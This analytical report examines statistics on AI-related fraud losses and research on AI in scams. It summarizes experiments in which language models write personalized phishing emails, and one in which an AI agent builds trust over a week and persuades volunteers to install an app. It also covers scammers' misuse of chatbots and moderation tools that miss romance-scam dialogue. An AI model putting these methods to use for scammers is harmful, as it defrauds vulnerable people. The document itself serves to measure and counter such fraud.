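CFA and news coverage of its update both linked the rise in losses to AI. CFA's $6.3 billion figure for AI comes from a label that IC3 first used in 2025. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint gets the label if it refers to AI, whether or not a scammer used AI.

### What the label records

According to the website Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told the news site The Register that it finds AI-related complaints through victims' statements and the keywords they use, and that the number could be higher.

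IC3 gave the label to 22,364 complaints in 2025, or 2.2% of the total. Their reported losses were $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

Descriptions of these complaints often imply more than the definition does. The FBI writes of scams "involving AI" and of a "likely AI-nexus". Its announcement, as reproduced in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, presents the $893 million as what AI cost Americans. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the investment losses in this group "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although a complaint can receive the label without anyone confirming that AI was used.

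The FBI also breaks the complaints down by crime type (the averages and percentages come from dividing its figures):

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Reported losses | Share of all losses for that type | Average per AI-related complaint | Average for all complaints of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
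| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% | $15,600 | $19,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% | $1,700 | $1,400 |
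| All other listed types | 3,886 | $56.4 million | 1.9% | $14,500 | $7,600 |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, compared with 41% of all losses reported to IC3. Calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble get much of the publicity but account for very little of the reported losses. The FBI puts losses from these "distress" scams at a little over $5 million, and doesn't make clear whether that figure covers only complaints that mention AI.

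The table's rows add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves out 8,868 complaints and about $95 million. This is odd because the FBI says the label becomes available only after someone selects a crime type.

The FBI may have built the table from an incomplete set of complaints. In its section on AI, it counts 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million. In its section on cryptocurrency, it counts 8,712 such complaints, with losses of $742 million. The $83 million difference would explain most of the $95 million missing from the table. If so, much of the missing money probably went into investment scams, and the $632 million is slightly too low. Even adding all the missing losses would bring it only to $727 million.

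### Why the $6.3 billion is not extra

CFA multiplied the reported losses by its usual 7.1:

$893,346,472 × 7.1 = $6.34 billion

The $6.3 billion is already part of the $148.2 billion national total, because IC3 included the AI-related complaints in its own total. The Consumer Federation of America's July press release twice describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the national total, which, taken literally, would bring it to $154.5 billion.

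The mistake seems to be confined to the press release. The Consumer Federation of America's updated report gives the same $6.3 billion without suggesting that it is additional to any other amount. However, the website beSpacific reposted the press release's claim unchanged on August 31.

CFA's other categories overlap in the same way. About $4.5 billion of the AI estimate is also in its $61.4 billion estimate for investment scams, and most of it is in the $80.7 billion estimate for cryptocurrency. "AI-enabled fraud" is a loose name for the group, which includes 763 complaints about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence.

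### AI that victims miss, and AI that wasn't there

The count misses scams in which the victim never noticed the AI, and these could be most of the scams that use it. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved, because losses in investment complaints that mention AI were $632 million, while total investment losses were more than $8 billion. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from those numbers. The remaining losses include both scams in which victims missed the AI and scams that didn't use it, and the complaints don't show how much was lost to each. SecureWorld took the FBI's argument further and called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling".

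The figure for complaints labeled as AI-related would be a floor only if scammers had used AI in every one of those cases, but many investment scams mention AI only as a sales pitch. In *The AI Deception Machine*, written testimony to the Senate's aging committee, Winters (2026) explained that scammers attract investors with AI buzzwords and usually claim that AI can trade cryptocurrency for them at a huge profit. Scammers can make that claim without using any AI, but a victim who describes the scheme accurately will still write "AI" in the complaint.

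This could be a large error, because investment scams make up so much of the AI-related losses. Without them, the $893 million would fall to $261 million, or 1.3% of all reported losses. Excluding them all is extreme, since some of these scammers surely did use AI, and Winters describes deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) of "experts" recommending investments. But neither the FBI nor CFA separates the two kinds of case.

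A complaint may also mention AI when the scammer didn't use it. The victim may wrongly suspect that a chatbot wrote a fluent email, or may mention having asked one whether a website was genuine. If IC3 relies on keywords, it could flag either complaint.

An example shows how little the 2.2% says about actual use. Take 1,000 complaints, of which 22 mention AI:

| | If AI use is common | If AI use is rare |
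|---|---|---|
| Scams in which the scammer used AI | 200 | 10 |
| Victims of those scams who mention it | 20 | 5 |
| Other victims who mention AI anyway | 2 | 17 |
| Complaints with the label | 22 | 22 |

Scammers use AI twenty times as often in one case as in the other, and IC3's figure would be identical.

Multiplying by 7.1 doesn't help, because it adjusts only for victims who never file a complaint. In this example, CFA's method would turn the 22 labelled complaints into 156 AI-related scams. Applying the multiplier to actual AI use would give 1,420 scams if AI is common and 71 if it is rare, so CFA's estimate could be about a ninth of the true number or more than twice it. The method also assumes that victims who didn't complain would have mentioned AI as often as those who did, and there is no evidence on that.

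People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, including people who gave no age. This is despite Senator Kelly's warning in CFA's press release that AI was making scams against older people more convincing. Scammers may use AI on them less, or older victims may be less likely to recognize it. When older people did mention AI, their losses averaged about $112,000 per complaint, nearly three times the average for their age group.

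### Do AI-related cases cost more?

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, almost double the $20,699 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the kinds of scam involved rather than from the use of AI itself.

Investment scams are by far the costliest common type, and they make up 32% of AI-related complaints with a listed crime type, compared with only 9.5% of all complaints with a listed type. A group with that many investment scams would have a high average loss even if AI made no difference.

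A fairer comparison looks at similar scams:

| Complaints with a listed crime type | AI-related | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, investment scams | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | $18,200 | $16,700 |
| Average loss, all listed types | $59,200 | $26,400 |

Within each group the gap is much smaller, 22% for investment scams and 9% for the rest.

If each AI-related complaint had cost the average for its type, across all 26 crime types, losses from the 13,496 complaints would have totaled about $667 million, or $49,400 each. The mix of crime types therefore explains about 70% of the gap between $26,400 and $59,200. Actual losses were $799 million, about 20% more than the $667 million expected from the mix.

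Nearly 90% of that excess comes from investment scams. Outside them, the difference depends on two small groups of complaints, 135 about business email compromise and 63 about copyright and counterfeiting. The second group had losses of $10.1 million, and one or two large claims could account for most of that. In the remaining types combined, AI-related complaints had slightly lower losses than average. Romance and tech support scams, where a convincing chatbot ought to be useful, both had lower average losses when the victim mentioned AI.

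The higher average for investment scams fits three explanations. AI may help scammers take more from each victim. People who have lost a lot of money probably write longer, more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. A promise of automated AI trading might also attract bigger deposits, whether or not the AI exists.

### A first year shows no trend

The FBI didn't record the label for 2023 or 2024, so we don't know whether the $893 million for 2025 is less than the 2024 amount or several times as much.

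Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Complaints that mention AI can account for at most about a fifth of that rise, and would reach that share only if no complaint had mentioned AI in 2024, which is very unlikely. Any larger role for AI would have to come from cases in which victims didn't mention it.

Winters makes the case for a larger role from the timing. In the testimony, Winters compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning, and argues that losses have exploded since generative AI became commercially available, which Winters dates to the end of 2023. The testimony's own figures don't show an acceleration:

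| Period | Losses reported to IC3 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | $3.5 billion to $6.9 billion | 97% |
| 2021 to 2023 | $6.9 billion to $12.5 billion | 81% |
| 2023 to 2025 | $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion | 67% |

Losses grew by more dollars in each period than in the one before, but by a smaller percentage. The same is true with a starting point at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Losses almost tripled in the three years before that and doubled in the three years after. The timing is therefore poor evidence that AI affected losses, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because growth might have slowed even more without AI.

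A second year of data will give only limited evidence of whether scammers are using AI more. The number of AI-related complaints could double in 2026 because they are, but also because victims have become quicker to suspect AI or because more scammers are selling fake AI investments.

### The Better Business Bureau's figures for Wisconsin

Figures from Wisconsin already show how hard such increases are to interpret. The Better Business Bureau (BBB) runs Scam Tracker, a website where people can report scams. On August 10, 2026, its Wisconsin branch announced that reports mentioning AI had risen 238% in the first seven months of the year, and that the average loss in those reports had risen 618%. WisBusiness published the press release as *AI-powered scams on the rise in Wisconsin, driving higher consumer financial losses* (2026).

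| January to July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All scam reports | 1,154 | 2,683 |
| Reports mentioning AI | 13 | 44 |
| Share of all reports | 1.13% | 1.64% |
| Share of AI reports with a loss | 30.77% | 54.55% |
| Average loss, AI reports | $778.12 | $5,586.95 |
| Median loss, AI reports | $46.24 | $105.67 |
| Largest loss, AI reports | $3,000 | $118,000 |

The percentages are impressive mainly because they are based on so few reports. BBB doesn't say how many of the AI reports involved a loss, but 30.77% of 13 is 4, and 54.55% of 44 is 24. The breakdown by type of scam confirms the 24. Online purchases and counterfeit goods made up 70.8% of the cases with a loss, which is 17 out of 24, and the other percentages also correspond to whole numbers of cases.

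The averages therefore depend on four people in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Multiplying them back gives total losses of about $3,112 and $134,087. In 2025, one person lost $3,000 and the other three lost $112 between them. In 2026, one person lost $118,000 and the other 23 lost about $700 each. Without that one case, the average for 2026 would have been lower than the published average for 2025, and BBB would have had a 10% fall to announce instead of a 618% rise. (Removing the largest loss from both years gives a rise from $37 to $700, but the $37 comes from three people.)

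The $118,000 case is also a doubtful example of a scammer using AI. Someone on social media persuaded the victim to invest in what looked like an AI trading platform. The victim saw excellent returns, made a small withdrawal without trouble, and then put in more than $100,000 from a retirement account. Fake investment platforms usually work this way, and BBB's description doesn't indicate that the scammer used AI, only that the platform was presented as an AI product.

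Some of BBB's other examples are just as uncertain. They include companies whose chatbots keep customers from reaching a person to cancel an order. That may well be dishonest, but it is very different from using a cloned voice or a deepfake.

Scam reports to BBB in the state that mentioned AI rose from 13 to 44 in 2026. They would have risen to about 30 if they had only kept pace with all scam reports, which rose 132%. The difference could be the start of a real increase, but with numbers this small, a change in share from 1.13% to 1.64% would occur by chance nearly one time in four.

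BBB's data also have the same weakness as IC3's, since they come from people who chose to report. Most of the losses are small. The national median was $93 in 2025, according to BBB (2026), and the Wisconsin median for all scams in the first seven months of 2026 was $82. The data therefore provide very little information about the large investment losses that dominate CFA's estimate.

The number of reports had already been growing quickly. BBB's *Top scams in Wisconsin* gives a 74% increase for 2025 and describes it as a surge in scam activity. IC3's complaints from the state rose 73% that year. A quirk in one system is unlikely to have produced such similar increases in both, but a growing willingness to report scams could have. Each new report is also another chance for somebody to mention AI.

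## What AI changes for scammers and their targets

Complaints show what people lost and, at best, whether a victim noticed AI. To find out what AI contributes, researchers have tested it on separate steps of a scam. The money an operation takes in depends on four numbers:

money taken = people contacted × share who respond × share of those who pay × average payment

AI could raise any of them, or make the work behind them cheaper. Most experiments measure only the share who respond.

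Romance scams that lead to fake investments take a lot of work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them forced to work there by traffickers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust with them. The other 13% were managers, who took over to extract the money and also ran the technology and the laundering. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87% as the share of scam labor that AI could take over, but the figure comes from a single division.

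### Finding targets

AI changes little for scammers who buy lists of names and phone numbers and send millions of identical texts, because they don't need to know who they are writing to. Chinese-language online markets sell these lists, along with ready-made social media profiles and mass-texting tools, according to *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026). Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments for governments and businesses.

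AI matters more when a message has to fit its recipient, like an email that seems to come from a colleague. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started with only email addresses at a university. Their software searched the web for each person, summarized what it found and wrote a tailored email. This cost about $120 for 4,010 people, or three cents each, and took about 45 seconds per person on one graphics card. Writing 100 such emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each.

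Having more information about a person didn't make the AI's email more effective. Among people with little information about them online, 12.7% clicked the link, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the software paraphrased long profiles so heavily that few personal details survived. A better model might preserve more of them.

Romance and investment scammers mainly want to know whether someone has money and is open to manipulation. They usually find out by asking in the first few conversations, and they drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical. AI can reduce the labor this takes, but the scammer still needs the target to answer.

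### Writing the first message

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, drew more clicks than ordinary scam emails but far fewer than emails designed by experts. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI and human experts did equally well. The AI emails came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the team's summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. But the experiment divided 101 people into four groups of roughly 25, so either AI or the experts could still be considerably better.

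| Experiment | People | Ordinary or generic scam email | AI-written email | Email tailored or designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% clicked | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding's follow-up, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 7,700 | 4.1% | 3.7% generic, 10.0% personalized | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues ran by far the largest and most realistic test. They sent the emails to people's real inboxes during a university's phishing training, after a briefing that told recipients to delete anything suspicious. The 24.2% rate for hand-tailored emails comes from only 99 recipients, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the 10.0% for the AI's emails.

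They conclude that personalization by AI nearly triples the click rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because everyone who got a personalized AI email had some information about them online, while most of those who got a generic email apparently had none, and people with none clicked less. Among recipients with information online, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked on the generic AI email, depending on how much information there was. When people with similar amounts of information are compared, personalization raised clicks by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. That range is rough because few people in those groups got the generic email.

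On the other hand, the team used small, freely available models on its own hardware. The leading commercial models of 2026 are far more capable, so 10.0% is a poor estimate of what the best AI can do.

Reuters (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on older people, who account for a large share of reported losses. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. Heiding then sent several of them to each of 108 volunteers from a retirement community and a seniors' computer club in California. About 11% of the volunteers, or around 12 people, clicked. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can fool older people but not that they work better. The 11% is also not directly comparable to the 5.8% success rate Reuters mentions for tests that employers run on their staff, because the 5.8% is a share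 of emails and the 11% is a share of people who each received several.

Personal details can make a scam more convincing, but they can also give it away. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their job. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Details that were wrong or didn't fit the workplace made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details themselves, including a coworker's name, which a scammer would have had to find out.

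AI changes how much work it takes to tailor an email more than how often the email succeeds. In the university test, each click took people about half an hour of writing, while the AI's emails cost about 30 cents per click. That makes it worthwhile to tailor emails to thousands of ordinary employees, where a scammer might once have tailored them only to the finance director.

A click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. One of the Reuters volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but the bank blocked the $200 charge. None of these experiments included a bank, a request for money or a chance to reconsider. The extra people who click on a more convincing email may also be less likely to pay than those who would have clicked on a less convincing one. Nobody has measured this, so we can't assume that losses double when clicks do.

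### Cloned voices

People are bad at telling a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, made clones of 220 speakers with a commercial service and played them to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking:

| Pair of clips | How often the median listener heard one person |
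|---|---|
| Two real recordings of the same person | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The difference between 83% and 11% is a good measure of how much cloning adds over an impostor who has a similar voice. The other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They recognized 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

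Most other studies put listeners' accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to a research review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Accuracy can be lower even when listeners know the voice. In one experiment in the review, participants who knew a university professor recognized a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening lines of scam calls about fake bank alerts, taxes and prizes. The listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. The AI voices were generic, not cloned, and all the human clips came from two people hired online to read a script. Listeners judged most of the human clips to be AI, perhaps because the readers sounded stilted. The experiment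 is too small to show that people in general now do worse than chance.

The listening experiments don't show whether cloning makes scam calls more profitable. Callers were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before they could copy a voice, and a bad line or sobbing can explain why the voice sounds odd. To measure the effect of cloning, researchers would have to run the same scam call with a cloned voice and with a human impostor, then compare how many people agree to pay. The listening experiments don't make this comparison, and they leave out the panic of a supposed emergency, which might make people less critical, and the chance to ask the caller a question, which might expose a fake.

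Existing evidence suggests that AI makes scammers more successful at impersonating a particular person but does little for other calls. A scammer posing as a tax official, for example, doesn't need a particular voice.

### Building trust

AI could save the most labor in the weeks of friendly chat that come before an investment scam. Gressel and colleagues ran the only experiment here that tests AI in a long relationship. They told 22 volunteers they would chat with two people over seven days, but one was an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, without the romance. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

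About 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, or roughly ten people and four. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on emotional trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener.

The result is striking, but there are several reasons not to apply it directly to scams:

- The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the difference may come from the apps.
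- The human partners had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular university jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and, often, a boss who punishes them for missing quotas.
- The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Many real targets never answer the first message, and others lose interest.
- Installing a free app costs nothing. A person may do that for a pleasant stranger and still refuse to send $50,000.

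The volunteers came mainly from a university, and Gressel and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that less technically skilled people would be easier to fool. But when the researchers told the volunteers afterwards that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers may also have had suspicions they would have taken more seriously if money had been involved.

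Scam compounds already use AI for this stage, though mostly as a writing aid. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Some compounds were testing systems that let one worker handle several victims at once, but nobody reported an AI running the whole relationship. Insiders said this was because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message.

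Those interviews are from 2024 and 2025, and prices for a given level of AI have been falling, so the calculation may have changed. Even without full automation, AI translation lets a compound target countries whose languages its workers don't speak. AI probably lowers the cost of building trust and widens the pool of victims. It may also raise the success rate, but the evidence for that is one experiment with 22 people.

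### Taking payment and moving the money

AI seems to matter least once the victim is ready to pay. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds hand this stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Senior staff read the victim's mood, deal with objections and decide when to show a profit or block a withdrawal. Scammers can also get a fake trading website cheaply without AI. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over $200.

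Face-swapping software can help a little earlier in the scam. Insiders described short video calls in which a worker appears with the face from the profile pictures, which reassures a victim who has begun to doubt. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, has also reported on criminals who used AI to sell synthetic identities, which could help scammers get past the checks at banks and exchanges.

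Scammers need people willing to launder the money, and the laundering described in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) doesn't depend on AI. The article gives Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. These totals cover all kinds of crime, not only scams. The Chinese-language networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. Burns Koven describes marketplaces that hold payments in escrow and let criminals rate the launderers, much like an ordinary shopping site.

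### What AI companies report

AI companies can see what scammers type into their chatbots, which complaints don't show. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the people it banned had mostly added AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. That fits what the compound workers told researchers.

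Scammers appear to have automated more of their work since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and workers who prompted ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI called the combination unusual. Anthropic's 2025 report also described a chatbot for romance scams.

The newest cases show how flexible these groups are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to pose as police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes scams and fraud among its seven kinds of misuse.

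These reports are good evidence that scammers use AI, but they can't show how much money it brings in. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they see only the activity they detect on their own products. A scammer who runs a freely available model on a private computer, as Czybik and colleagues did, never appears in these reports. Both companies also have an interest in looking vigilant and in presenting AI as one tool among many. A rise in cases could mean more scams or better detection.

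Former scam workers have no commercial interest in protecting an AI product's reputation. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, called it the most-used AI tool among scammers. Such interviews include only people who got out of the compounds, so their accounts tend to be some months out of date.

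### Scams that bought AI tools

Chainalysis has the most quoted figures on whether AI makes scams more profitable. Some scammers buy face-swapping software, deepfake tools or language models from Chinese-language sellers and pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. Burns Koven compared scams that had visible payments to such sellers with scams that had none:

| | With links to AI sellers | Without | Ratio |
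|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes these numbers as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims and persuade them better. The claim about persuasion is doubtful. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for scams linked to AI sellers and $133 for the others, though this is rough because it divides a median by an average. Nearly all of the difference in daily revenue therefore comes from more payments rather than larger ones.

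Even the larger number may not be due to AI. Big operations have more money to spend on tools of every kind, and they make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one to an AI seller. The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI, since Burns Koven acknowledges that many buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. A compound where everybody uses ChatGPT on a consumer account would count as having no link to AI.

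Other figures in the same testimony show how misleading this type of comparison can be. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are packages for building fake websites, took in 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. Both multiples are higher than the one for AI. Buying any of the three is probably mostly a sign that a scam is a large professional operation, rather than the cause of its higher takings. Chainalysis sells fraud-detection software that uses AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI is needed to counter scammers' use of AI.

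Chainalysis's totals are more useful. The company estimates that scammers worldwide took about $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which it had identified $14 billion by January 2026. CFA's method puts losses in cryptocurrency-related complaints at $80.7 billion for the United States alone. If CFA is right, Chainalysis finds at most about a fifth of the money. That is possible, because Chainalysis counts only payments to wallets it has linked to scams, and because complaints can mention cryptocurrency when the victim paid in some other way. But cryptocurrency payments are recorded publicly even when victims don't report them, so a gap this wide is another reason to suspect that CFA's multiplier is too high.

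Chainalysis's figures also don't show explosive growth in scam revenue since generative AI arrived. Scammers received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, so the 2025 estimate is at most about 40% above the lowest year's total. But losses reported to IC3 tripled between 2021 and 2025. The difference may be because Americans make up a growing share of victims, or because a growing share of American victims report their losses. Chainalysis may also have become worse at finding scam wallets, although it keeps revising its totals upward as it finds more.

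### Other causes, and how to separate them

Organized scam compounds were growing before ChatGPT existed. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and Burns Koven cites estimates of hundreds of thousands of trafficking victims behind such operations. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian company Prince Group, with overseeing forced-labor compounds, and authorities moved to seize more than $15 billion. A larger workforce would contact more people even without AI.

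Cryptocurrency mainly affects the last two numbers in the formula. A victim can send the money in a retirement account abroad in minutes, and the transfer is hard to reverse. Scammers often tell older victims to feed cash into cryptocurrency machines, which bypasses a bank's checks on transfers. More than half of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 came from complaints that mention cryptocurrency, compared with 4% from complaints that mention AI.

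Criminals can also rent or buy most of what they need. A kit called Lighthouse offers hundreds of templates for fake websites, and scammers used it to set up about 200,000 sites in 20 days, according to Burns Koven. One of its customers was responsible for the fake E-ZPass toll messages that reached millions of Americans in 2025. Scammers can also buy lists of potential victims, or find victims through social media advertisements, which earn money for the social media companies.

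AI and the other causes of scam losses multiply each other's effects, so AI may not have a single well-defined share of the increase. Suppose that AI alone would have raised losses from $100 to $150, that the growth of scam compounds alone would have raised them to $200, and that both together raised them to $300. Of the $200 increase, AI accounts for $50 if counted first and $100 if counted last. A more sensible question is how much people would have lost if scammers had not had AI but everything else had happened as it did.

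Chainalysis could help test whether AI raises scammers' revenue by following operations before and after they first pay an AI seller, and comparing them with similar operations that start paying later. A jump in revenue soon after the purchase would be much stronger evidence than the 4.5 ratio. But a growing operation might buy AI and hire staff at the same time, so researchers would also need to know about its workforce.

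Bans offer another way to test how much AI helps scammers. When OpenAI bans a scam network, it could share the network's cryptocurrency wallet addresses with outside researchers, who could check whether the money coming in falls and how quickly it recovers. Little change would suggest that the scammers had easy substitutes, including other AI models, or that AI hadn't mattered much to them.

If AI translation is important to scammers, losses should have risen fastest in countries whose languages few workers in scam compounds speak. Scammers could already communicate with English-speaking victims, so AI's effect on American losses may be smaller than elsewhere.

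Chainalysis found that since about 2022, payments to romance and investment scams have dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year, which suggests that people in East and Southeast Asia run them. If AI were taking over the conversations, the drop should shrink because chatbots can work through the holiday, although it might remain if managers still had to be there to collect the money.

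The most direct approach would be to examine the messages, recordings and payment records from a random sample of complaints, preferably together with devices seized from scammers. The scammers' own records would be especially useful because AI-written text is hard to identify from the text alone.

### Using AI to stop scams

Filters that look for harmful language miss scams that consist of friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 250 AI-generated dialogues for each of several kinds of scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams but only 2% of romance-baiting dialogues, and it flagged those few for the wrong reasons. The tools from OpenAI and Google caught none of the tax or e-commerce scams. Those two look mainly for abuse and toxic language, so their results show a gap in the tools available to developers more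 than a fault in the tools themselves. The test didn't cover the account-level investigations that led to OpenAI's bans.

Email filters have a similar problem. In the university experiment, Czybik and colleagues let their emails bypass the spam filter so that they would reach people. They also ran 3,949 emails through the university's commercial security systems, which flagged one. Real scammers reuse senders and websites, which gives filters more evidence to detect a scam. The bank BMO told Reuters that it blocks 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month, but that count doesn't show how many get through.

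Training people to hear the difference between real and cloned voices doesn't look promising either. Brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but didn't make them better at identifying it, according to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, though at least one earlier study found that training helped. Hanging up and calling the person back, which is close to what Winters recommends, works without anyone having to recognize AI.

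Warnings during a call may be more useful. In the *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) experiment, participants watched a video of a scam call from a fake prosecutor's office, and AI warnings made them more suspicious. But the researchers had told them beforehand that the call might be a scam, and watching a video is much less stressful than taking the call. Such research also includes few older people. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes an AI detector for scam conversations. Its two user studies had 145 participants in total, only two of whom were 65 or older.

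Stopping the payment would protect victims however the scammer had persuaded them. Chainalysis's product for this, Alterya, uses AI to recognize scammers' accounts and wallets before a customer sends money. Burns Koven told the Senate that it had reduced fraud by up to 60% at leading cryptocurrency exchanges and prevented more than $300 million in losses over 12 months. Both figures come from Chainalysis, which sells the product. The 60% is the best result, and the losses prevented depend on how many of the blocked customers later paid the scammer some other way. The $300 million is about 0.1% of the payments Alterya monitors in a year, at the current rate of $23 billion a month.

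An exchange could settle this fairly easily by applying the software to a random half of its customers first and then comparing losses in the two halves, including money customers sent through other companies. It would also need to count how many genuine payments the software delayed.

Better detection won't help much if customers ignore the warnings. Burns Koven says that customers go ahead more often than not when a cryptocurrency business warns them that they are about to pay a scammer. Burns Koven also says that companies have no clear legal basis for refusing to send a customer's own money. Chainalysis wants Congress to let them hold suspicious payments temporarily and to protect them from liability when they do.

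## The role of online platforms and the remedies proposed

CFA wants to stop scams well before victims pay. Its main proposal is that platforms verify advertisers, because it believes most scams start on social media, particularly Meta's services.

### Where scams begin

The Consumer Federation of America's (CFA) most prominent figures on platforms are 57% for Facebook, 22% for Instagram and 8% for WhatsApp. They come from a survey that the Better Business Bureau (BBB) carried out for its 2024 report. BBB asked people who had already reported a scam to it which platforms were involved, and respondents could name several. CFA used the figures in both editions, so the July update sets them beside losses from 2025. The March edition explains that the percentages show how often victims named a platform, not how much money they lost there. The July update omits this explanation.

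In BBB's newer survey, Facebook is still far ahead at 56.1%, followed by Instagram at 17.5%. But TikTok, at 11.3%, has overtaken WhatsApp, at 8.2%, so Meta no longer owns all of the top three.

The 57% also can't be Facebook's share of all scams. Of the roughly 146,000 reports that BBB published for 2025, only 13.5% listed social media as the means of contact. Most people who answered the platform question had probably met the scammer online.

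The FTC's data are more useful because they include money. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), people reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) gives the FTC's totals for other channels:

| How the scam began | Losses reported to the FTC | Share of FTC reports with a loss | Share of all BBB reports | Median loss, BBB |
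|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $2.1 billion | 28% | 13.5% | $64 |
| Website or app | $1.1 billion | 31% | 13.9% | $84 |
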